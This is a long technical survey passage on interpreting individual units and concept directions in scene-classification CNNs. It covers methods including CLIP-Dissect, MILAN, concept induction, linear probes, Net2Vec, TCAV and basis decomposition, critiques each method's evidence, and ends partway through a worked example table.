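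Changing the search method can change a description's meaning more than its score. For one unit, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits outside dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the dataset provides no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers exactly the same pixels but applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

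Mu and Andreas's unit 106 was in ResNet-18, where beam search usually finds the best formula, so search errors are unlikely to explain much of what they reported. A perfect search also does not reduce the bias towards longer formulas, and it may fit chance patterns in the images even more closely. It is guaranteed to find the best formula only among those up to the chosen length that are built by adding one new concept at a time.

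### Replacing the fixed list of concepts

A formula can only combine concepts that someone has outlined in the images. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin remove this limit by using a segmentation network that accepts any list of concepts, given as words, and marks where each concept appears. The rest of the method is unchanged, including the five activation ranges.

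They tested it on all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a Places365 ResNet-18 to compare its formulas with ones based on human outlines of the same ADE20K images. The two versions shared 86% and 91% of their concepts in the two weakest ranges, but only 56% in the strongest range, where formulas are most specific. Some of the disagreement is about wording. For example, a unit labelled "CD player" with human outlines became "video player" with automatic ones, though both labels probably refer to the same boxes. Other disagreements come from errors by the segmentation network, which often marked upright tanks as arcade machines.

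A hundred people then looked at samples of the regions that activated a unit and rated the formulas from 1 to 5. Both versions scored 3.53 for how many of their concepts appeared in those regions. The automatic version scored slightly higher for whether the concepts were at the right level of detail (3.19 against 2.98) and relevant to recognising scenes (3.34 against 3.13). These ratings are useful because they do not depend on IoU, and they suggest that automatic outlines lose little. Both kinds of formula are imperfect, though, since people on average did not find all the listed concepts in the regions.

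Researchers can also extend the list after inspecting a unit. Unit 1's formula consisted of near-synonyms, such as "trade name" and "brand name", and had an IoU of 0.093. The unit's images appeared to show shop windows, so La Rosa and Gilpin added words for these, and the score rose. The program could reject the new words, which gives some protection against wishful thinking. But the researchers chose the words by looking at the same images used to calculate the score, so this result also needs to be checked on fresh images.

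All the scene networks in these studies are convolutional, and the formulas describe their final convolutional layers. The studies do not test whether concepts combine in the same way in earlier layers or in vision transformers.

### Which concepts belong to a scene?

Even a perfect description of a unit does not explain why the network called a photograph a bedroom. For that, one also needs to know which concepts make a bedroom. Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, take this information partly from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph, which is a database that links everyday concepts to one another. They use it to give each scene two lists of "core concepts":

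- The broad list contains every concept that ConceptNet links to the scene and that people have also marked in photographs of it. For a bedroom, it includes the bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp.
- The narrow list is meant to identify the scene. It keeps only concepts that appear in a large share of the scene's photographs, with that share set as high as possible while every scene still has a different list. The two most common concepts are eligible even if ConceptNet does not link them to the scene. For a bedroom, the narrow list includes the bed and nightstand.

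For each photograph, the researchers then find the concepts whose outlines overlap sufficiently with the active region of some unit. They compare these detected concepts with a scene's core list:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{core concepts of the scene that the units detect}}{\text{all core concepts of the scene}}.$$

If a network mistakes a bedroom for a utility room, coverage should be higher for the "utility room" list than for the "bedroom" list. Coverage of the true scene's list should also be higher in photographs that the network classifies correctly. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on ADE20K, with a list of each scene's ten most common concepts for comparison.

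| Core list | Errors where the predicted scene has higher coverage | Coverage of the true scene, correct predictions | Coverage of the true scene, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common concepts | 42.5% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Broad list | 78.0% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Narrow list | 50.3% | 49.6% | 44.1% |

The broad list matches the network's errors well, which suggests that many mistakes occur when the network detects the wrong scene's concepts. The narrow list matches only half of the errors. The knowledge graph adds little for correct predictions, since the narrow list separates right from wrong answers by 5.5 points and the simple list by 5.1. All these results are correlations, and a photograph of an unusual bedroom could cause both low coverage and a wrong answer.

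Guan and colleagues also used ConceptNet to merge concepts with similar meanings, such as "chair" and "armchair", before matching them to units. This raised the average IoU by up to 26%. The abstract gives the improvement as more than 23 percentage points, but the paper's formula defines it as a relative gain. A 26% gain on the 0.059 that Mu and Andreas found for single words would give about 0.075. Some increase is expected for the reasons given above, because a merged concept works like a ready-made OR. Its advantage is that the words are grouped by meaning rather than by how well they fit a particular unit.

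Finally, the researchers tried to use core concepts to improve the classifier. Silencing units that mostly detected concepts outside the core list raised accuracy by about 1.3%, and retraining the network to predict core concepts as well as scenes raised it by 3.27%. The largest gain came from adding a support vector machine that received the network's internal activations and the coverage scores for all scenes. This raised accuracy from 52.96% to 67.11% on ADE20K, but only from 29.26% to 32.27% on OpenSurfaces, which mainly labels materials. The coverage scores depend on human outlines of the objects in each photograph, which the original network was not given. The comparison also lacks a support vector machine trained on the activations alone, so the 14-point gain cannot be attributed to concepts the network had already detected.

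## Can units be labelled without outlining every object by hand?

Network Dissection and the methods that build on it compare units' activations with outlines of objects. A segmentation network can draw the outlines automatically, but only after people have outlined thousands of images to train it. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this manual work. One labels units with words or captions from a model trained on images and text. The other, concept induction, needs only a list of the objects in each image, and searches for what distinguishes the images that activate a unit from those that don't.

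### Choosing a word with CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns any image or text into a list of numbers, and its training brought the list for each image close to the list for its own text. The method has three steps:

1. The program calculates the CLIP similarity between each probing image and each entry in a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. The images need no labels.
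2. It runs the same images through the network under study and records the average of each unit's activation map for each image.
3. It gives each unit the word whose similarities fit the unit's activations best.

The measure of fit in the third step matters a great deal. Ordinary cosine similarity works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. CLIP-Dissect uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. For unit $k$ and word $t$, the score is

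$$\text{score}(k,t) = \sum_i \log\big(1 - w_{k,i}\,[1 - p(t \mid x_i)]\big) - \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP gives to the word for image $x_i$. The weight $w_{k,i}$ falls from 0.998 for the unit's top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The last term, $p(t)$, measures how well the word fits the top images of the layer's units in general, so subtracting its logarithm penalises words that would suit almost any unit. A complete mismatch between word and image lowers the score by about 6.2 for the top image and by only 3.5 for the hundredth, so one odd image cannot rule out a word that fits the others.

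Oikarinen and Weng first tested CLIP-Dissect on the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, because each output unit's correct label is its class name. With Broden's concepts as the word list, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58.05% of the 267 units whose class appears in Broden, compared with 43.82% for Network Dissection. This is a good result for a method that used none of Broden's annotations. But output units are trained to respond to whole-scene classes, and hidden units may not respond to anything as easy to name.

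People had to judge the labels for hidden units. Two evaluators looked at the top ten images for each of 50 randomly chosen units per layer and scored each label 1, 0.5 or 0. A larger group of online workers later rated up to 200 units per layer from 1 to 5.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Evaluators' mean score (0 to 1) | Workers' mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.805 | 3.83 |
| Block 1 | 0.635 | 3.58 |
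| Block 2 | 0.635 | 3.56 |
| Block 3 | 0.410 | 3.33 |
| Block 4 | 0.695 | 3.71 |

Labels fit best at the two ends of the network. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61 in a check across two networks, so the workers' ratings are less impressive than they look. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 69.7% of the ResNet-18's units are interpretable. Because they set the cut-off so that labels above it would average 0.75 on the evaluators' scale, the 69.7% includes some units with poor labels.

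CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. It is faster partly because it ignores where in the image a unit is active, but this also causes errors. In networks trained on ImageNet, it labelled a unit that probably detects stripes as "zebra" and one that probably detects blue as "underwater". Because CLIP compares words with the whole photograph, CLIP-Dissect could similarly label a unit in a scene network that responds to pillows as "bedroom".

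As with Network Dissection, the labels fit only a unit's strongest responses. They usually matched images from the top 0.1% of activations, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things.

### Writing a caption

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which generates a phrase for each unit instead of choosing a word. It can therefore describe a unit in a scene network that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

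MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what the regions have in common. To train it, the researchers had three people describe each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, including an AlexNet and a ResNet-152 trained on Places365. MILAN picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

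$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d),$$

where $E$ is the set of marked regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe them as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability of that description for any unit at all.

Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has a probability of 0.04 for these regions and 0.0001 in general. An ordinary captioning model would output "objects". MILAN scores "objects" at −1.70 and "grass near animals" at −1.38, so it outputs the more specific phrase.

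The researchers tested MILAN on networks left out of its training. They used BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, to compare its descriptions with people's.

| Network | Network Dissection | Logical formulas | Ordinary captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN's descriptions are the closest to the human ones, though on ResNet-152 they are barely closer than those from ordinary captioning. The comparison favours MILAN because it was trained on the same kind of phrases used as the standard, while a correct one-word label may score low just for being short. Hernandez and colleagues present the test mainly as a sanity check.

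MILAN made some large errors, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, and sometimes used vague phrases such as "similar color patterns". *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) attributes this kind of weakness to MILAN's small training set, which may lead to poor descriptions of units unlike those in it. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested several labelling methods by generating pictures from each label and comparing the unit's responses to them with its responses to ordinary photographs. Label quality varied considerably between methods, and labels for earlier layers were generally less accurate than those for later ones.

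### Searching for what the images share

CLIP and MILAN's captioning model are themselves neural networks, so nobody can follow step by step how they arrive at a label. Concept induction replaces them with logical reasoning. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a scene classifier trained on ADE20K photographs. For each neuron, the procedure is as follows:

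1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and find the neuron's highest activation.
2. Call a photograph positive if it reaches at least 80% of that maximum and negative if it reaches at most 20%. Leave out the rest.
3. Link the objects listed for each photograph to classes with exactly the same name in a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia.
4. Search for a class, or a combination such as "footboard AND chain", that fits the positive photographs and not the negative ones.

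The method uses only the names of the objects in ADE20K, not their outlines. A program called ECII carries out the search and ranks the expressions it finds by coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|},$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative photographs, $Z_1$ is the set of positives that fit expression $E$, and $Z_2$ is the set of negatives that do not.

This example uses a hypothetical neuron with 10 positive and 90 negative photographs. The last column shows the result of weighting positives and negatives equally, as in balanced single-class accuracy.

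| Expression | Positives that fit | Negatives that do not fit | Coverage | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 8 of 10 | 87 of 90 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Road | 10 of 10 | 50 of 90 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Teapot | 0 of 10 | 89 of 90 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

"Crosswalk" scores highest on both measures. But "teapot", which fits none of the positive photographs, gets much higher coverage than "road", because nearly all the photographs are negative and hardly any of them show a teapot.

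This weakness probably affects real labels too. Every label chosen in the ADE20K study had a coverage of at least 0.96, including some that failed completely in later tests. "Paper towels AND jar" scored 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures found with those words activated the neuron. If only a few photographs reach 80% of the maximum, any rare pair of objects that happens to appear in them will separate the two groups almost perfectly.

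A looser cut-off can instead produce labels that are too general. In an early version of the work, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tried counting every photograph with an activation above 50% of the maximum as positive. For one neuron, the top 50 expressions used only 15 different words, including "table", "floor", "ceiling" and "window", which fit almost any room.

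### Results on ADE20K and SUN2012

The network in the ADE20K study, a ResNet50V2, sorts photographs into only ten classes: five rooms of a home (such as bedrooms and kitchens), conference rooms, and four outdoor scenes (streets, highways, skyscrapers and building facades). Its validation accuracy was 86.46%. The researchers examined the 64 neurons of its dense layer, the fully connected layer just before the output. Fourteen never activated, which left 50 to label.

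To test a label, the researchers searched Google Images for it. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures in a first batch activated the neuron. On the remaining pictures, they used a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares ranks, to check whether the neuron responded more strongly to pictures found with its own label than to those found with other labels.

They tested labels from two other sources in the same way. CLIP-Dissect chose from its usual 20,000 words. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, received the lists of objects in the positive and negative photographs and had to name what set the positives apart.

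| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Of these, passed the significance test | Distinct confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, which is true by number of distinct labels, but GPT-4 provided confirmed labels for more neurons. One of GPT-4's two failures may be a misprint, since the table gives a z-score of −2.4 with a p-value of 0.164, and that z-score normally corresponds to about 0.016.

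Of GPT-4's 27 confirmed labels, 25 name a type of place, such as "bathroom" or "street scene". Concept induction more often names objects, such as "night table" or "crosswalk", which are more useful for finding out what a scene classifier relies on. CLIP-Dissect did badly, labelling seven neurons "restaurants" and one "mississauga", after the Canadian city. Many words in its word list are of little use for describing parts of a room.

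A neuron can fail to respond to the concept in its label even when the layer as a whole contains information about that concept. No picture of paper towels and jars activated the neuron with that label, but a linear classifier using all 64 activations identified such pictures with 84% accuracy.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure on SUN2012, a set of SUN photographs with annotated objects. They again used ten classes and a dense layer of 64 neurons, this time in an InceptionV3 network with a validation accuracy of 92.71%. They confirmed labels for 32 neurons, of which 29 also passed the significance test.

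These 32 neurons have 24 distinct labels, compared with 20 neurons and 19 distinct labels in the earlier study, which used ADE20K. The newer study compares 32 with 19, which mixes a count of neurons with a count of labels. Both counts improved, but the network changed along with the photographs, so either could be the reason.

Some of the new labels are also uninformative. Six neurons are labelled "snowy mountain" and two are labelled "skyscraper", but both labels are among the ten classes the network learned to recognise. A neuron one step before the output may just be combining evidence for its class.

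The confirmations are not entirely stable either. In the second batch of pictures, five of the 32 neurons fell below the 80% threshold that had qualified them. The neuron for "bedroom AND duvet" dropped from 85% to 65%. With only 20 pictures per label in that batch, changes this large can easily be due to chance, but they still make a result just above 80% weak evidence.

### How often do confirmed neurons respond to something else?

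The rule for confirming a label uses only pictures of the labelled thing, so it would confirm any label for a neuron that responded to every picture. Several neurons respond to almost every picture.

| Study | Label | Pictures found with the label that activate the neuron | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN2012 | Crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
| SUN2012 | Snowy mountain (neuron 0) | 95% | 53% |
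| SUN2012 | Fence | 99% | 78% |
| ADE20K | Crosswalk | 89% | 29% |
| ADE20K | Central reservation | 96% | 85% |

The crosswalk neuron in the SUN2012 network is about 3.5 times as likely to respond to a picture found with its label as to another picture. For the fence neuron, the ratio is only 1.3. The fence neuron still passes the significance test, because its average activation is 2.96 for fence pictures and 1.80 for others. A difference can pass this test and still be too small to show whether a particular picture contains a fence.

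Search results are an imperfect standard. A search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name, and some results for "crosswalk" were computer-generated images. Pictures found with other labels may also contain the object, so some apparent false responses are probably correct. For example, a search for "field" could easily return pictures of fences, but fences are unlikely to appear in 78% of a collection that also includes pictures of sinks, duvets and toilets.

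The confirmed labels are weaker still because of how "activate" is defined. The ADE20K study describes its percentages as the share of pictures that reach 80% of a neuron's maximum. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) gives the crosswalk neuron's maximum as 10.90, so a picture would have to reach 8.72. The same paper reports that 91% of the crosswalk pictures in the second batch passed, with a median activation of 4.13. These figures conflict, because the median would be at least 8.72 if 91% of the pictures had reached that threshold. A later analysis lists the same percentages for the first batch under "above zero", so a confirmed label means only that most pictures found with it activate the neuron at all.

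*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how often neurons respond to pictures of things other than what their labels name. For each label, the researchers calculated the share of such pictures that activated the neuron above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of its maximum. They call this share the label's error margin. They also tested groups of neurons with related labels, counting a picture only if it activated every neuron in the group.

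| Label | Neurons | Pictures with the label, above zero | Other pictures, above zero | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

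A higher threshold removes most of the false responses, but it also removes correct ones. The analysis gives the share of correct responses only for activations above zero. For example, the crosswalk neuron's median activation for crosswalk pictures is 4.13, which is 38% of its maximum, so a threshold at 40% of the maximum would miss more than half of these pictures.

Combining neurons looks more promising. Requiring all three skyscraper neurons to respond cuts the false responses to 29.1% and loses few skyscrapers. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 20%, so the neurons tend to respond falsely to the same pictures.

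The error margin is the share of pictures without the labelled object that activate the neuron, but Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. For the label "buffet", they state that when the neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12% of cases. As with the Monarch unit, however, most activations can be false when few pictures show the object. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet, the neuron will respond to at most 84 of them and to about 1,225 of the others, so about 94% of its responses will be wrong. Their interpretation would be roughly right only if about half of all pictures showed buffets.

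They also checked whether the error margins hold for other images, using 1,050 ADE20K photographs to which online workers had added missing labels. The rate of false responses was significantly lower than on the web pictures for 13 of 33 labels at the lowest threshold and for 23 at the highest. But it was clearly higher for some labels. At the 20% threshold, it rose from 12.4% to 25.8% for "buffet" and from 6.8% to 16.4% for "crosswalk". They reported that false responses fell overall in a final test, but it included only labels that had already passed the earlier tests, so that result was almost inevitable. An error margin measured on one set of pictures is therefore only a rough guide to the error on another.

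Both scene studies examine only the layer directly before the output, in networks that choose between ten classes. Telling a bathroom from a highway takes far less detail than separating the 365 classes of Places365, and neither study shows whether concept induction would work on the convolutional layers of a larger scene classifier. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026) applied the method at three depths in networks that classify crop images. It used measured properties such as texture instead of object names, and confirmed 27.4% of the links it tested between neurons and image properties.

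## What if a concept is spread over many units?

The methods described so far label one unit at a time, so they miss any concept that a layer represents only through several units. Paper towels and jars may have been one example in the ADE20K study of concept induction, and there are probably many more, since the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts. As Fong and Vedaldi point out in *Net2Vec* (2018), a layer with far fewer units than the concepts it has to distinguish must use combinations of units for at least some of them.

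The rotation test showed that random combinations of units are harder to name than single units, but it did not include combinations chosen to track a concept. Several methods look for such combinations, called concept directions.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest of these methods. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without changing anything. For each layer $k$ with activations $h_k$, they train a separate classifier,

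$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

to predict the network's own classes. The "bed" probe described earlier has a single output, and its list of weights is a concept direction for beds.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' validation error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Later layers cannot contain information about the photograph that earlier layers lack. The error falls because the layers gradually turn the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

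High probe accuracy does not show that training made a concept readable to the probe. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probes on randomly initialized, untrained layers had an error of only 2%, compared with 8% for a probe on the raw pixels. A probe's accuracy is more informative when compared with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network.

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained probes for 660 objects and parts on the last convolutional layers of four Places365 scene classifiers, a kind of network Alain and Bengio did not test. The mean average precision was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG-16, 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50. Each probe had to decide whether its concept was present at a particular position, which is harder than recognising, for example, that a photograph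 shows a room likely to contain a bed. The probes on ResNet-50 used 2,048 values and those on AlexNet only 256, which may explain part of the difference in precision. The probes on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 both used 512, so the number of values cannot explain the gap between those two.

Some objects are harder to decode than the scenes they are supposed to explain. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an explanation of "bathroom" that uses toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder for a linear probe to learn than "bathroom" was for the scene classifier. If a network recognised bathrooms by first recognising toilets, we would expect toilets to be easier to learn than bathrooms. However, the probes used activations from a network trained on ImageNet, and toilets might be easier to decode from the activations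 of a scene classifier.

The main objection to probes is that they can find information the network never uses, as with the object-counting transformers described earlier. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this objection on AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. They sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by average activation and by selectivity (how much more strongly a unit responded to one class than to others). They trained a probe on each group, then silenced the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

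Probes did best on units with a strong preference either for or against the class. But silencing the units with a strong preference against the class did not harm its recognition. Recognition suffered most from silencing units that were both selective for the class and highly active. Even then, the effects varied. Silencing one group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places out of 1,000, while no group moved "junco", a kind of bird, by more than 60.

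Hayne and colleagues suggest that probes are still somewhat useful because the units they pick out partly overlap with the ones that matter. Each unit contributes to many directions, so silencing whole units is an imprecise way to test a single direction. The experiment therefore does not rule out that the network uses the direction a probe finds. It also did not include a scene classifier.

### Net2Vec: weighting units to outline a concept

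Net2Vec asks how much better a combination of units matches a concept than the best single unit does. It starts like Network Dissection, by marking the positions where each unit is among its top 0.5% of activations. It then learns a weight for every unit in the layer and predicts the concept's outline as

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $A_k(x)$ is unit $k$'s activation map for image $x$, $T_k$ is the unit's threshold, and the bracket is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. A position belongs to the predicted outline if $M$ is above 0.5.

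Suppose the direction for "bed" gives a weight of 2 to a pillow unit, 1 to a fabric unit and −4 to a sofa unit. Where only the pillow and fabric units are active, the sum is 3 and $M$ is 0.95, so the method marks a bed. If the sofa unit is also active, the sum drops to −1 and $M$ to 0.27, so the method does not mark a bed, although the pillow unit alone would have marked one in both places.

Fong and Vedaldi tested the method mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They learned the weights on one part of Broden and scored them on another. A second version predicts whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The table shows how often the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

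| AlexNet layer | Outlining the concept | Detecting it anywhere in the image |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% of concepts | 87.8% of concepts |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A combination of units should have some advantage over a single unit, because it has up to 256 adjustable weights in conv5. Overfitting cannot explain the advantage, since the scores come from images that weren't used to choose the weights. But overfitting probably explains many of the cases where a single unit detected a concept better. Of the 133 such concepts in conv5, 103 had no more than 20 training images.

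The combinations work without using every unit in the layer. In conv5, detection accuracy reached its best with about 50 units for most kinds of concept, and came close to its best with 15 for scenes. Outlining objects took about 16 units, and outlining colours took 128. Fong and Vedaldi also tested VGG-16 and GoogLeNet networks trained on Places365. In the networks trained on scene or object labels, combinations outlined concepts two to four times as well as single units did.

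Describing a layer by its single units is compatible with describing it by directions. For 82% of concepts in conv5, the units with the best individual IoU also tended to get the largest weights in the concept's direction. Concepts also share units. One unit, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps to outline all three.

Each concept's weights can also be compared with those of other concepts, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the directions closest to "bedroom" were "headboard" (0.90), "bed" (0.85), "pillow" (0.84) and "footboard" (0.82). Headboards appear mostly in pictures of bedrooms, so the classifiers for "headboard" and "bedroom" learned from many of the same images, and their directions would be similar even if neither singled out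 the headboard. These similarities therefore don't establish that the network represents bedrooms by combining concepts such as beds and pillows.

Net2Vec shares the main weakness of probes. It finds the combination of units that works best for the researcher's task but does not test whether the next layer uses that combination.

### TCAV: does the class score change along the direction?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, adds a measure of the network's own response. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced the method, which works as follows:

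1. Collect images of a concept, such as beds, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in layer $l$. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the concept.
3. For each photograph $x$ of the class, calculate how fast the class score would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$:

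$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

4. Report the share of photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Here $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. For example, a layer with two units might have the bed direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the gradient of the "bedroom" score is (2, −1) for one photograph, then $S = 1.6 - 0.6 = 1.0$, and a small step towards "bed" raises the score. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.9) for another photograph, then $S = -0.3$, and the same step lowers the score. If $S$ were positive for 90 of 100 bedroom photographs, the TCAV score would be 0.9.

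Even a meaningless set of images produces a direction. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

The original tests used two object classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and a network that grades eye disease. The TCAV scores matched common sense in simple cases, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Better evidence came from the caption experiment described earlier, where the scores closely followed each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, but none of the networks in these tests classified scenes.

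Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, devised a similar check for scene classifiers. They pasted dogs into photographs of ten kinds of scene. When a network was trained with dogs only in the bamboo forests, removing the dogs cut its accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When a network was trained with dogs in every scene, removing them cut that accuracy only from 95% to 93%. A sound method should therefore give "dog" a higher importance score in the first network. Yang and Kim compared TCAV and six heat-map methods on tests of this kind and concluded that some methods assign importance to objects that matter little, and that the ranking of the methods depends on the measure.

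#### What can make a TCAV score misleading?

A TCAV score counts only the sign of $S$, so a tiny influence counts as much as a large one. In a ResNet, the class scores are weighted sums of the last pooled layer's outputs, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every photograph. All the signs therefore agree, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that when a concept has almost no influence, slight changes in the example images can flip these signs, and collecting more examples does not fix this. They replace each 0 or 1 with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the value changes around $S = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$, $S$ values of 0.1 and −0.1 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. This makes the score more stable, but it does not help if the direction represents something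 other than the intended concept.

A concept's direction can depend heavily on the example images used to calculate it. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated directions for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal. The classifiers behind the directions worked well on both datasets. Given a random image with the concept and a random image without it, they scored the first higher 92% of the time on ADE20K and 88% on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. For "rock" it was −0.02, and for "ceiling" 0.27. Two random directions among 512 units would usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09, so most of these pairs are barely similar.

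Two classifiers can make similar predictions and still have very different directions, because a layer's activations vary much more along some directions than others. This may not matter for a probe, but it matters for TCAV, which measures how the network's output changes when the activations move along the classifier's direction.

TCAV scores can also mislead when concepts are correlated. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. One of its classes was "striped triangles", whatever their colour. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not depend on red. "Red" still had a high TCAV score, because its direction was similar to the direction for "triangle". Repeating the procedure with new random images does not remove this error, because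 red and triangles are correlated every time. The same problem arises in bedroom scenes, where beds, pillows and headboards tend to appear together.

Scores can also differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues tested 16 concepts on six classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For 2.1% of the combinations, the concept appeared to help the class in half the layers and harm it in the other half, and for 14% the results differed considerably between layers. A direction can also represent a concept at a particular position, such as stripes on the left of the image. Ceilings are nearly always at the top of a photograph, so a "ceiling" direction may partly represent any pale area there.

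Nicolson and colleagues recommend calculating directions in several layers, checking how similar the directions for related concepts are, and mapping which positions contribute to a direction. These checks can reveal an unreliable score, but they cannot separate two concepts that always occur together in the example images. The experiments used artificial images, ImageNet and photographs of skin, but did not include a scene classifier.

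### Interpretable Basis Decomposition: dividing up a class score

Interpretable Basis Decomposition divides the evidence for a scene among named concepts and reports how much is left over. It works on the last layer before the class scores, where the score for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot a + b_k$. Here $a$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ the class's weights. The method takes a direction $q_i$ for each concept from a linear probe and writes the class weights as

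$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r,$$

where $r$ is the remainder. The program adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that makes the remainder shortest while keeping every $s_i$ positive. Multiplying both sides by $a$ divides the score for a particular photograph in the same way:

$$w_k \cdot a + b_k = s_1 (q_1 \cdot a) + \dots + s_n (q_n \cdot a) + r \cdot a + b_k.$$

For a worked example, take a layer with three units, a "bedroom" class with weights (7, −1, 2), and no constant. The bed direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the lamp direction is (0, 0, 1). The best fit uses 5 times the bed direction and 2 times the lamp direction. A photograph with activations (3, 1, 2.5) then gives:

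| Part | Weights | Contribution to the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
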